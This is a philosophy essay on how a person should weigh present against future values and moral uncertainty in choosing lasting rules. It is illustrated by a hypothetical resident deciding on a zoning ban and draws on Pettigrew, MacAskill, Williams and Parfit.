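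He uses an average rather than a total because a total can rank one life above another even when the person living it always thinks it worse. For example, a man of fifty with an incurable illness can either die now or live through one more year of decline. At every point in his life he thinks it better to die sooner, and rates that life at 101 and the longer one at 100. Adding up one rating a year gives 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter life and 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer, so the longer life has the higher total. The shorter life has the higher average, 101 against 100, which matches the man's own ranking.

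Before averaging, Bricker asks whether a desire depends on its own persistence. A diner who wants dessert after a large meal wants it only if he will still be hungry for it. If he won't be, his earlier wish does not conflict with his later one. But a writer who has worked all his life for posthumous fame may have wanted his masterpiece published even if he later stopped caring, as he does on his deathbed. Ana's love of the street could resemble either desire. If she wants the old houses to stay only as long as she enjoys them, her present desire gives her no reason to forbid flats in a future where she prefers them. A currentist would say that this desire doesn't give her a reason to want them permitted either. If, like a conservationist, she wants the houses to outlast her, her present and later values conflict.

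Bricker's method favours flats less than one might expect, because it also counts past preferences. Suppose Ana loves the street from twenty-five to sixty-five and wants flats from sixty-five to eighty-five, feeling equally strongly throughout. Her forty years of loving the street then count twice as much as her twenty years of wanting flats. Bricker mentions another version of prudence that ignores the past, which would count twenty years for each if Ana were choosing at forty-five.

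He also says that he is not trying to show that being prudent is rational. His account describes a prudent Ana but gives the actual Ana no reason to be prudent. It also implies that a person can be prudent by changing her preferences to fit the world. In one of his examples, a philosopher who loathes the countryside should take a job in Wyoming, because once there he would be happier with his life than he would ever be as a New York taxi driver. Similarly, if Ana would grow to love whatever the builders put up, it might be prudent for her to let them build it. If she would instead grow more attached to the old street because the ban had preserved it, voting for the ban would itself make her less likely to want flats, and her 0.2 would be too high.

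Another way to deal with conflicts between stages of a life is to imagine what the stages could agree on. Drawing on social contract theory, Bruckner argues in *Prudence and justice* that principles of prudence can rest on a hypothetical agreement about the conflict between a person's present and later preferences, just as principles of justice can rest on a hypothetical agreement between people with conflicting claims. Ana's forty-five-year-old and sixty-five-year-old selves, for example, might compromise over the code, with the younger accepting a few blocks and the older accepting that there will not be many.

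The older Ana would do badly in an actual bargain, though, because the younger Ana votes on the code and the older one has nothing to offer her and no way to refuse a deal. To treat the older Ana fairly, Bruckner has to make the agreement hypothetical, and then Dworkin's complaint about imagined contracts applies within a single life. If the younger Ana doesn't care what the two of them would have agreed, the imagined agreement gives her no reason to start caring. She has to give her later self some standing before she can use the bargain to decide how much to concede.

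### Averaging present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and after training, police work would probably suit her slightly better than conservation work does now.

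For each possible future, Pettigrew's rule takes a weighted average of how much the person's different selves value what happens in it, with weights that add up to 1, and multiplies that average by how likely she now thinks that future is. In Ana's case, we leave out her past selves and treat the whole burden of the staged rule as falling on her present self.

| | Permanent ban | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|
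| Ana now | 100 | 94 |
| Ana at sixty-five, if she still loves the street | 100 | 100 |
| Ana at sixty-five, if she has come to want flats | 50 | 100 |

If her present and later selves each have a weight of 0.5, the ban is worth 100 in the future where she still loves the street and 75 in the one where she wants flats. She has a 0.2 chance of wanting flats, so the ban's expected value is 95. The staged rule is worth 97 in both futures, so she chooses it. If her present self has a weight of 0.7 and her later self 0.3, the ban's expected value is 97 and the staged rule's is 95.8, so she chooses the ban. The two options are equal when her present self has a weight of 0.625 and her later self 0.375. The later self's weight is then 0.6 times the present self's, which is the same threshold for *w* as before.

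The method's recommendation can depend on how finely one describes the possible futures, a technical problem that Pettigrew discusses at length. In his example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. If the description includes only that he becomes a parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it also includes whether the child turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and his values shift as he finds out, adopting scores 0 and he should not adopt. Pettigrew argues that the problem can be overcome, but it is a reason to be cautious about a difference as small as the one between 97 and 95.8.

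Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how much weight a person gives to past, present and future selves, and says that the limits he does find are closer to moral requirements. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary for the blog Open for Debate, he describes something like a moral duty to give future selves some weight, because present decisions affect them, while perhaps giving the present self a bit more. Past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. If Ana went without holidays in her twenties to buy a house on an old street, that might count in favour of keeping the street old.

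This is a difficulty for an argument from self-interest. If Ana is only permitted to give her later self enough weight, she is not irrational to give it less. If she is obliged to, the obligation resembles one she might have to Ben, and Cordasco's argument again depends on a kind of morality.

Pettigrew suggests that people should give more weight to the selves to which they are more closely connected, an idea he takes from Parfit. Selves can be connected by shared memories, beliefs or values. But this could work against Cordasco, because a self that has come to want flats shares fewer values with the present Ana than one that still loves the street. If Ana gives the unchanged self a weight of 0.5 and the changed self 0.3, the ban wins narrowly, by 97 to about 96.8. She would then be discounting her later values because they had changed, which is when Cordasco wants her to take them into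 account.

This is less damaging because, under his rule, Ana should consider only futures she can place under her present broader values. If she now values good neighbourliness, and at sixty-five wants flats so that young families can live nearby, her later preference fits a value she already holds, even though her views on rooflines differ.

### What a currentist can still accept

A currentist can still tell Ana to consider her later values. MacIntosh describes several ways such values can matter to someone whose only reasons come from her present desires.

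Ana may want her later desires to be satisfied, just as someone who expects to crave a drug can want now to have a supply when the craving comes. More generally, she can want her later life to go well, even if she doesn't yet know what that will require. She may also need to satisfy a later desire to achieve something she already wants. A writer who isn't hungry buys food for tomorrow because he wants to work then and won't be able to on an empty stomach. Similarly, if Ana wants to keep living near her friends into old age, she may need a flat with a lift, whether or not she likes flats.

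MacIntosh's last route works even if Ana has no sympathy with her later self, because she can treat her future values as a fact to plan around. His example is someone who would most like a very demanding career but expects to be overtaken by a desire for children. Since that desire would probably ruin the demanding career, he should train for a less demanding one, which he has a better chance of keeping. Similarly, Ana might expect that at sixty-five she and many of her neighbours will campaign to repeal a complete ban. A code that allows a few blocks on the main road might survive, and so protect more of the old street than a ban that the town abolishes. She would then support a compromise even with *w* at zero.

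The same kind of planning can lead in the opposite direction. Pettigrew describes a man called Fernando whose pension scheme invites him to irreversibly commit a tenth of his retirement income to charity. He wants to give the money, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave it to his children. If only his present desires count, his expected change of mind is a reason to sign. Ana could similarly respond to her doubts by asking for a ban that takes a three-quarters vote to repeal. Cordasco assumes that people who expect their values to change will want open rules, but a person with a low *w* may want the rules locked precisely because she expects to change.

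So a currentist's support for open rules depends mainly on how much people care now about what they will want later. Shemmer shows that this can be a concern for later desires as desires. If a person thinks her well-being consists in getting what she wants, then caring about her future well-being means caring about satisfying whatever desires she will have. For her, *w* measures how strong this present concern is. Shemmer thinks many people have this concern, but he does not estimate how many, and nobody knows how many would have a *w* of at least 0.6.

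Even people who care about their future can lose sight of it, and Shemmer uses this to defend a middle view. He thinks temptation, fear, anger and social pressure often distort people's judgment of how much they care about things. He imagines Ilya, who is twenty and about to go on a long drive with friends. Ilya knows they will urge him to speed, and that under pressure the risk of an accident will seem less important to him than it is. He therefore adopts a policy of treating his future reasons as important, and makes it hard for himself to overturn, just as a constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law. Under this policy, a present desire to speed still counts, but less than it otherwise would.

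An ordinary resolution would not be enough. In Shemmer's example, a person decides to stop at two glasses of wine and sticks to it because a noisy bar is a bad place to reconsider. He loses that justification if the conversation turns to drinking policies and he has time to think. Ana will have months to think about the code, so she can't justify sticking to a policy by saying she is too busy to reconsider it. But time to think won't help her if resentment of a particular builder distorts her judgment throughout. If she knows she is prone to this, she has a reason to bind herself before the campaign starts, perhaps by deciding to give her later wishes a weight of at least 0.7.

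This is still a currentist view, since the policy protects what Ana really cares about now. If her real concern for her later wishes is only 0.3, Shemmer's argument gives her no reason to raise it. The argument also depends on people being able to tell a distorted judgment from a genuine change of mind. Richard Holton, whose work on temptation Shemmer draws on, thinks that when people give in to temptation, their values often really have changed for the moment. If so, Ana may have no truer level of concern for the policy to protect when she is angry.

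### Setting preferences aside or ranking them

Suppose Ana votes for the staged rule because she wants the rest of her life to go well by the standards she will have then. This counts as abstraction, because she gives her love of the street less weight than she would if she thought only about the street. But she has not set aside her present preferences as a whole. She has let her present preference about her future outweigh her present preference about houses. Someone who gives up smoking because she would rather live longer does much the same.

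Cordasco could accept this description. It makes his argument instrumental again, because keeping the code open serves an end that Ana has today. But his conclusion would then apply only to rational people who already care enough about their later values, rather than to every rational person who may change.

Ana must also avoid counting this concern twice. If she reached her figure of 6 by asking how much worse the staged rule would be, all things considered, she may already have allowed for the possibility that she will want flats. Adding the expected lock-in loss would then exaggerate the case for openness. The comparison works only if the 6 measures how much worse the staged rule is by her present tastes, and the 10 measures what she would lose by her later ones.

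Some people will rank highest the preference that Cordasco wants them to discount. A neighbour who has spent thirty years saving old buildings may regard that work as the centre of her life and want it to outlast any change in herself. She might care more about the buildings than about the wishes of a future self who wanted flats there. Currentists such as Frankfurt, who hold that the desires a person identifies with are the ones that represent her, would see no mistake in this. Ana is more likely to persuade her to support the staged rule by arguing that a total ban is unlikely to survive the next election.

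## Does moral uncertainty give a different reason from a mere change of values?

Ana's neighbour wants the old buildings to stay even if her own tastes change, so the thought that she might one day want flats doesn't move her. She might hesitate if someone asked whether it was wrong to keep other people out of the neighbourhood. A change in her tastes would only mean that she wanted something else, whereas if the ban was unjust, she would have been wronging people all along, even in the years when she felt sure.

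Suppose Ana supports flats by the time she is sixty-five. She may have met families living in damp rooms because the town had no space for them, and concluded that she never had a right to exclude them. If that conclusion is correct, she has learned something. Or she may just have grown bored with old houses, in which case her new values are no better informed than her old ones. This kind of change is called value drift.

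Ana has to decide how much her later wishes count now if she expects her values merely to drift, but not if she expects to learn more about what is right. She already wants to avoid wronging people, so an unjust ban would be a mistake by her present standards. Even a currentist can accept this reason, provided he cares now about doing right. The reason also applies to people whose lives Ana could never lead. She will never belong to a religious community that accepts no converts, but she could be mistaken about what she owes its members.

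### What learning is worth

Suppose Ana has 0.7 credence in theory A, under which residents are entitled to keep their neighbourhood as it is, and 0.3 in theory B, under which excluding people who need homes is a serious wrong. Theory A supports the ban, and theory B supports a permanent right to build. The figures below measure how morally good each outcome is, assuming that value under A and value under B are comparable.

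| | If A is true | If B is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench A's rule now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Entrench B's rule now | −10 | 20 | −1 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Leave the choice to a later view unrelated to the truth | 4 | −8 | 0.4 |

If Ana must decide today, she should entrench the ban. Waiting for the truth is worth 12 more than entrenching the ban now, so she should wait if the loss from delay is less than 12, including any wrong the town does in the meantime.

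The last row describes drift. Ana has a 0.7 chance of later favouring A and a 0.3 chance of favouring B, whichever is true, and she will act accordingly. This yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, which is worse than entrenching the ban now. The extra option does harm only because the later Ana will use it without knowing any more than she does today. She may still have a separate, prudential reason to leave room for tastes she drifts into, which the table leaves out.

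Ana probably can't tell which row applies to her. Let *q* be the chance that she will come to hold the true view through learning, and 1 − *q* the chance that her values will merely drift. Leaving the choice open is then worth 13*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*). If waiting doesn't reduce this value, leaving the choice open beats the ban when *q* is above about 0.05. If waiting reduces the value by 5, *q* has to be above 0.44. So even a small chance of learning can justify a delay that loses little, but not one that loses a lot.

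MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use the same method to value moral information, meaning anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim. In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. She could buy bed nets against malaria, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or fund campaigns for cage-free eggs, which would spare 380 million hens one year each in a cage. She is 99% sure that sparing the hens is worth nothing, and gives 1% credence to the view that sparing a hen one year in a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns therefore have an expected value of 38,000 healthy human years, so she should buy the nets. If she could first learn the truth, she would have a 1% chance of switching to the campaigns and gaining 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years in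 expectation, or $3.7 million at the nets' price per year of healthy life.

The value falls quickly if her source is unreliable. If she consults the majority opinion of philosophers and it is right 90% of the time, it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because neither answer would change her decision. Ana could use a much weaker source because she is almost undecided. If it were free, a source that was right 54% of the time, whichever theory was true, would be just good enough.

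### Following one theory, averaging or bargaining

Ana may have to vote before she learns anything. The simplest policy is to follow the theory she finds most credible, which means entrenching the ban. Under that policy, she would also see no point in waiting, because if A is true, waiting yields at most the 10 she can have today.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) point out that what this policy recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Ana's 0.7 credence in A is split evenly among three versions of A that disagree about parks but all support the ban. Each version then has about 0.23, so B becomes her favourite at 0.3. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, but that policy, too, ignores how much is at stake.

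MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Ana would therefore choose the option with the highest average in the last column of the table. She would switch to B's rule if her credence in B rose above a third, because more is at stake if B is true.

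These policies can lead to different choices, as Newberry and Ord illustrate with a diner called Kira. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates' welfare matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare does, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Her most credible theory favours the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible. Expected choiceworthiness probably favours the lentil curry, which would disappoint her slightly but is not seriously wrong on any of the views.

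Averaging has the opposite weakness, because a theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others. If Ana gives even a tiny credence to the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, that view could determine the whole zoning code, since digging foundations kills insects.

Newberry and Ord suggest an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, so an option that almost nobody supports cannot win by chance.

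In Ana's parliament, A has seventy delegates and B has thirty. Without a deal, they expect a 70% chance of the ban and a 30% chance of B's rule. A's delegates value that prospect at 4, and B's delegates value it at −8. Suppose someone proposes waiting until the truth is known. Each side is certain of its own theory and expects to be proved right, so A's delegates value waiting at 10 and B's delegates value it at 20, before the cost of delay. Both sides will accept if the delay costs less than 6. Averaging would justify a delay costing up to 12. The parliament's limit is lower because A's delegates do fairly well without a deal. If all the delegates expect drift instead, waiting is worth exactly as much to them as having no deal, so neither side gains from it.

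Majority preferences in a parliament can also form a cycle, with one majority preferring the first option to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. Deciding everything at once would solve this, but would be far too complicated. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should repeal its earlier decisions, which is an important question for anyone choosing a lasting rule.

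Lloyd offers a partial answer in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He gives each moral theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and lets the theories' representatives trade, including over future choices. In one of his examples, a representative gives up its theory's share of a first sum of money in return for influence over a second sum that has only a 20% chance of arriving. If the second sum arrives, the contract directs about 75% of it to that theory's preferred use. The figure would have been 55% if the representatives had known the money was coming, and Lloyd thinks the person should now follow the terms they would have agreed to with that knowledge. By analogy, Ana shouldn't treat a bargain over the code as final if the town learns something that would have changed it.

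One could instead divide things up in proportion to one's credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it natural for a donor torn between two charities to split her money this way. A town could apply A's rule to 70% of its streets and B's to the rest. But some choices can't be divided, and dividing others is wasteful. If a donor gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the two gifts cancel out, although both of her moral theories rank buying bed nets above achieving nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore favour bargaining over simple division.

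### Comparing value across theories

Measuring a wrong under B as 20 on the same scale as a benefit of 10 under A needs a justification. Theory B might imply that one injustice is twice as bad as another without implying how either compares with anything in A. Halving B's figures would give the ban an expected value of 4, while doubling them would give it −5, and B's rule would then have the higher expected value, at 5.

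MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which killing someone scores −1,000 on ordinary morality and letting someone die scores −1. On a rival theory, the two are equally bad, but this could mean that both score −1,000 or that both score −1. The first version could greatly change a person's decisions, while the second would hardly affect them. MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons between theories are often possible, and propose voting methods for when they are not.

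Part of the case for waiting doesn't require comparing values across the two theories. If A is true, learning the truth yields 10, the same as entrenching the ban. If B is true, it yields 20, while the ban yields −20. Learning is therefore at least as good as the ban under each theory, and Ana needs a common scale only to weigh that gain against what is lost by delay. Drift is worse than the ban if A is true and better if B is true, so she cannot assess it without a common scale.

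Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued against moral hedging in 2015, on the grounds that we can't plausibly account for moral and empirical uncertainty together. The dispute concerns people who are unsure how much caution morality requires. Suppose that on one theory, housing fifty families for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of housing a hundred or none, while on a more cautious theory the certain fifty is better. On both theories, housing more families is better. But if Ana assigns the same value to housing none under both theories, and the same value to housing a hundred, then the value of housing fifty must differ between them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that anyone who is truly unsure how much risk morality allows should reject Standard Dominance, a principle Nissan-Rozen relies on. Whoever is right, the objection is to combining theories, so it doesn't affect the point that learning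 is at least as good under each one.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) tries to avoid the comparison. Ana asks how much she would want or dread the ban, supposing B were true, rather than how bad the ban is according to B. She asks the same question about the other view, so both answers measure the strength of her own desires. This approach also makes room for moral codes such as the Ten Commandments, which forbid things without assigning them values.

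Ana's answers may be less extreme than B's, because she would still love the street. If she valued an unjust ban at −8, and B's rule at 8 instead of 20, the ban would have an expected value of 4.6 and learning the truth would add 4.8 instead of 12. Makins's method suits Cordasco's argument because it gives Ana a reason based on her own ends. But it gives people who care little about morality little reason to keep the rules open to moral correction, and they may be the people who most need correcting. Makins accepts that such people may deserve moral criticism, but does not think they are pursuing their ends irrationally.

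Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects hedging entirely. She argues that one should do what is morally required, however uncertain one is, because otherwise believing a false moral view would excuse people who do wrong. On her view, Ana should support whichever code is actually just. Ana wants to do this but doesn't know which code that is.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

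Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, also denies that sincerity makes a grave wrong right. He argues that modern Western societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without recognising it, because almost every earlier society did, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams concludes that people should prepare to find out they are mistaken.

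His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% confident of each of fifteen independent claims, such as that there is no moral catastrophe in her country's prisons, its treatment of animals or its neglect of foreign poverty. Her confidence that all fifteen are true should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams thinks even that is too high, since the real list is longer and many of the risks are greater than 5%. As with changes in Ana's own convictions, though, the risk of at least one error is smaller if errors tend to occur together.

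A country can't insure against each of these errors separately. It might be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants, and it can't guard against a wrong that nobody has thought of. Williams therefore recommends general preparations. He wants societies to speed up moral and scientific progress, save money to compensate victims, avoid building towns that people can cross only by car, and write constitutions that people can change. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked further amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong about slavery.

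The same advice would make good rules easier to undo. In 1865 the United States abolished slavery by constitutional amendment, and few people today would want that to be easy to repeal. Williams can favour flexibility so strongly because he expects people to learn, and it would be much less attractive if they were as likely to forget as to learn. He acknowledges a related risk, that extreme measures to promote progress might turn out to be wrongs that need reversing.

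MacAskill raised a similar worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He used "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time, and argued that humanity should instead keep exploring different moral views. His case rests largely on advanced artificial intelligence, which he thinks could let whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. He recognised that preventing lock-in might require locking in some institutions. In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson had objected to a related idea, that humanity should avoid irreversible changes during a long period of moral reflection, on the grounds that this would take a powerful world government. Such a government could itself be hard to remove. The objection is weaker against a town that postpones a decision on its zoning code, though somebody still has to decide when the period of reflection is over.

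### Laws that reasonable people reject

Ana cannot observe her moral errors directly, but disagreement is a sign that she may have made one. Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* whether moral uncertainty supports the principle that governments should enforce only laws they can justify to every reasonable person. If a reasonable person thinks a law is unjust, there is some chance that it is. But a government that enforced only undisputed laws would also fail to enforce some just ones.

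Barrett and Schmidt offer reasons to worry more about enforcing unjust laws. Many plausible moral theories count coercion against a law, while none treats a failure to coerce as wrong in itself. In Ana's case this counts against the ban, which would coerce owners who want to build. The principle is also less restrictive than it sounds, since on many versions a law satisfies it if everyone thinks that law is better than having no law. Suppose two people each think it would be disastrous to have no law or to have the other's favourite law, but both find a third law acceptable. Someone with about 50% credence in each person's moral view would probably choose the third law, even though she could be certain that it was not the best.

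They tentatively conclude that governments should give considerable weight to public justification, but that high moral stakes can override it. When choosing a lasting rule, Ana therefore has a reason to take Ben's objections seriously as evidence, even if she never expects to share his preferences. This reason does not always favour inaction, because leaving families without homes is a grave wrong under theory B.

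### Can anyone tell learning from drift in advance?

Someone who expects to learn should not expect her confidence to rise or fall on average. If Ana is 70% sure of theory A, the average of her possible later levels of confidence, weighted by their likelihood, should also be 70%. Suppose she predicts 90% because nearly everyone who has owned a house for twenty years ends up agreeing with A. If those owners have learned something, she should become more confident of A now. But if they agree just because A is convenient for them, she is predicting that her views will drift without her learning anything.

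This test can reveal drift, but it can't prove that Ana is learning, because the drifting Ana in the table also has a 70% chance of ending up with A. With learning, unlike drift, her later view would have been different if the truth had been different, but she can't check that without already knowing the truth.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at one's record, such as how often studying ethics has changed one's mind and how much difference it made. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may be evidence of overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people often overreact to new arguments, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also keep people from changing their minds when they should. Studying moral philosophy or having more varied experiences at least gives a person more evidence. They also point out that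 philosophers are more likely than other people to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. That is weaker support, since philosophers may differ from the public for other reasons or influence one another.

Ana can still decide in advance which causes of change she would trust. She might trust a change that came from hearing from the families the ban had excluded, or from noticing that she condemned similar bans in other towns. She should be suspicious of one that came from a developer's offer for her house, or from wanting to fit in with new friends. Moving into a flat would be a mixed cause, because it would teach her what living in one is like but also give her an interest in thinking that flats are just.

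She can use these judgments to roughly estimate *q*, the chance that she will learn, and compare it with the threshold for the delay she is considering.

### If there is no moral truth

Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes. If there are no such facts, Ana seems to have nothing to learn except ordinary facts about rents and buildings, and the table's columns, "if A is true" and "if B is true", no longer have an obvious meaning.

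An anti-realist can give them another one. Ana might count a moral view as correct for her if she would hold it after learning the relevant facts, removing inconsistencies and considering the best arguments on each side. Discovering that her support for the ban conflicted with her other convictions would then count as learning, but getting bored with old houses would not. The calculation stays the same, with "the view Ana would hold on reflection" in place of the truth. It fails if she would reach different views depending on which arguments she heard first, because there may then be no single answer.

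Non-cognitivists, who are anti-realists, face a further difficulty because they hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs that can be true or false. Ana can be slightly confident that the ban is a grave wrong, or certain that it is a minor one. It is hard to see how a single strength of disapproval could represent both her confidence and the seriousness of the wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think non-cognitivists have little prospect of explaining moral uncertainty satisfactorily.

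A relativist who thinks each moral outlook is correct for whoever holds it, at the time she holds it, would think that reflection could change her moral views but not improve them. She could still have a reason to leave the code open if she cared now about living by whatever outlook she came to have, but it would be the same kind of reason she has to allow for a change of taste.

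## Which future values should rules leave room for, and which should they guard against?

Ana has several reasons to leave the code open, but they don't determine what it should be open to. By sixty-five she might want a flat with a lift, a late career in medicine, or a bylaw that stops foreigners from renting in the town. She can't keep every path open, because each one uses up land, money or attention. She would also rather obstruct some changes in herself than make room for them.

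### Two tests for a future that counts

Cordasco proposes two tests for whether a future counts for a person. The first, recognisability, requires that she can place it under a higher-order value she already holds, such as love, devotion, excellence or service. The second, uptake, requires that she could reach it by a feasible path, for example through study or by joining people who already live that way. A future that meets both must still be worth what people give up to keep it available.

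Recognising a future requires less than approving of it. Ana only has to see flats as a way of pursuing something that already guides her, even if she doesn't want them now and can't imagine enjoying one.

Cordasco illustrates the tests with a woman called Betty, who values service and can see treating patients as a form of it. To become a doctor, she would have to do preparatory study, pass an entrance exam, train full-time, practise under supervision and get a licence. At her age, and with her obligations, even the fastest route would take too long. Medicine is recognisable to Betty but out of reach, so she has no prudential reason to make sacrifices to keep that option open.

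This seems unfair to Betty, because the rules are partly what put medicine out of her reach. If only existing paths counted, the test would reproduce old exclusions. A country that barred women from its medical schools could have argued that no woman had a feasible path to medicine. Cordasco therefore also counts paths that people could create through a reform they can agree on at reasonable cost. If the country could cheaply set up a shorter course for people in mid-career, and many would take it, medicine would count for Betty. He adds that people must have an independent reason to want the reform, since otherwise any future would pass the test, given enough reform.

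It is not obvious what that independent reason could be. Betty wants the course because she might become a doctor, but that future counts only if there is already a reason to have the course, so it can't supply that reason. Patients in a town short of doctors would supply one, because they want the course for the doctors it would train. But this doesn't help people whose blocked path matters to nobody else.

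### Learning to value something new

These tests draw on two accounts of how people change. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" for the work of acquiring a value one does not yet fully have. Aspiration differs from a mere shift in taste because the person is trying to change. A newcomer to classical music may go to concerts, read about composers and practise listening closely, although she gets little pleasure from the music so far, because she expects to learn to hear what experienced listeners hear. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they depend on a value the newcomer expects to appreciate properly only later.

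A value can guide people who aspire to it before they hold it. Even a currentist can accept this, since someone who aspires already wants to learn. But Cordasco thinks rules should leave room for more than people's present aspirations. Five years before he wrote the article, he had no wish to study game theory and no interests that would have led him to it. Yet he kept coming across it, and it became central to how he thinks about rationality.

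L. A. Paul claims that nobody can foresee how parenthood will change them, and she calls such experiences transformative. A person who has never been a parent cannot say how much parenthood would be worth to her, so she cannot calculate its expected value. Read strictly, this would mean that prudence gives her no reason to keep such a future open. Cordasco replies that she can know what kind of good it would be without knowing how it would feel. For example, she can classify parenthood under love and a religious vocation under devotion.

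That may be enough to put parenthood on Ana's list, but it doesn't settle how much she should give up to keep it there. With flats, she could at least guess that she would lose 50 by being locked in. For a transformative experience, she would have to take the figure from people who have had it, without knowing whether she would respond as they did.

### How far does self-concern reach?

Parfit's view would allow many more futures than Cordasco's. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit distinguished two relations between the parts of a life. Two times are connected when there are direct links between them, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and they can have more or fewer of these links. They are continuous when a chain of such links joins them. At eighty Ana may remember nothing of today, but the two times are still continuous if each day until then she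 remembers the day before.

Cordasco takes Parfit to hold that a person should care about any later self to whom these relations join her, however strange that self's outlook. He objects that a chain of weak relations can connect Ana to a later self whose aims don't fit under any of her values. If she must protect those aims anyway, he sees no reason why she should not protect Ben's equally. Prudence would then become impartial morality, and the argument would no longer persuade anyone who cares only about herself.

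This is a good objection to giving every continuous future full weight, but it is weaker if Ana's concern may fade as the direct links become fewer, because she will have some links to even a very strange later self and none to Ben. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that imprudence can be morally wrong. He gave the example of a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and said the boy does to his later self what it would be wrong to do to somebody else. So Parfit and Cordasco could agree that Ana should protect a later self she barely recognises, but disagree about whether self-interest is the reason.

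### How broadly may she describe her values?

The results of the first test depend heavily on how Ana words her higher-order values. "Service" could cover nursing, soldiering, missionary work and informing on her neighbours to the police, since people who do these things often believe that they serve. Almost any life fits a value that broad, and Cordasco's complaint about Parfit then applies to his own test. If she instead words her value as "low roofs and big trees", no future with flats can pass, and she is again bargaining from her present preferences.

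Cordasco lets each person describe her own values. She must sincerely believe that a future fits the values she now accepts, as she describes them, but nobody else has to share those values or find them reasonable. This suits an argument from self-interest, but it also allows Ana to reach the answer she wanted, because someone who dislikes flats will tend to describe her values narrowly and can do so sincerely.

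She could guard against this by asking which values have guided her in matters unrelated to the code. If she drives an elderly neighbour to hospital and lends her garden for street parties, good neighbourliness is one of her values, whatever she thinks of rooflines. That heading would cover flats for young families but not flats that investors buy and leave empty, so it is narrow enough to exclude something.

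This remedy works less well for people who organise their whole lives around one thing. A man devoted to his church may be unable to place unbelief under any value he has, unless truth or honesty is among them. The tests then give him no reason to protect unbelievers, even if there is a fair chance he will become one. Cordasco accepts that prudential reasons do not extend to futures a person finds wholly alien. The argument will therefore be weakest for some of the people whose outlook would change most drastically.

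### Foreseen values that one now thinks worthless

A person can also expect to hold values that he now despises. Nagel imagined someone who lives for risk, spontaneity and strong emotion, and who believes that in twenty years he will care about wealth, status and a quiet life. Nagel thought this person could respond in two ways. If he is sufficiently convinced that his later values are worthless, he can refuse to let them count. Or he can treat both sets of values as preferences, under a wider principle that one should live in whatever style one chooses, and take some care not to ruin his chances of becoming respectable.

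Parfit used this case against the Self-interest theory, which would require the second response. The young man would have to consider whether signing a radical petition might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit found this indefensible for anyone who believes that ideals can be better or worse justified, because they would have to give equal weight to what they think right and what they think contemptible. Parfit concluded that a rational person gives priority to the ideals he accepts now.

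He did not extend this to every change. People can care about only a few of the many things worth caring about, and which ones they care about can change without any change in their judgments of what is worthwhile. Parfit stopped wanting to be a poet without thinking any less of poetry. Ana's fondness for old houses might fade in the same way, and her present ideals would then give her no reason to object to the change.

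The weight *w* that Ana gives to later losses can be negative when those losses come from values she now condemns, because she counts the frustration of those values as a gain. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will come to favour the bylaw against foreign tenants, and that its absence would then be a loss of 50 to her. If *w* is −0.5, her expected lock-in loss, as she counts it today, is −0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = −5. She would therefore give up as much as 5 to make the bylaw impossible.

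### Why a conviction need not survive to count

Some desires, unlike the diner's wish for dessert, are for things we want to happen even if we later lose the desire. Parfit imagined working for fifty years to save Venice from destruction. During those years, he would have wanted the city saved even if he later stopped caring about it.

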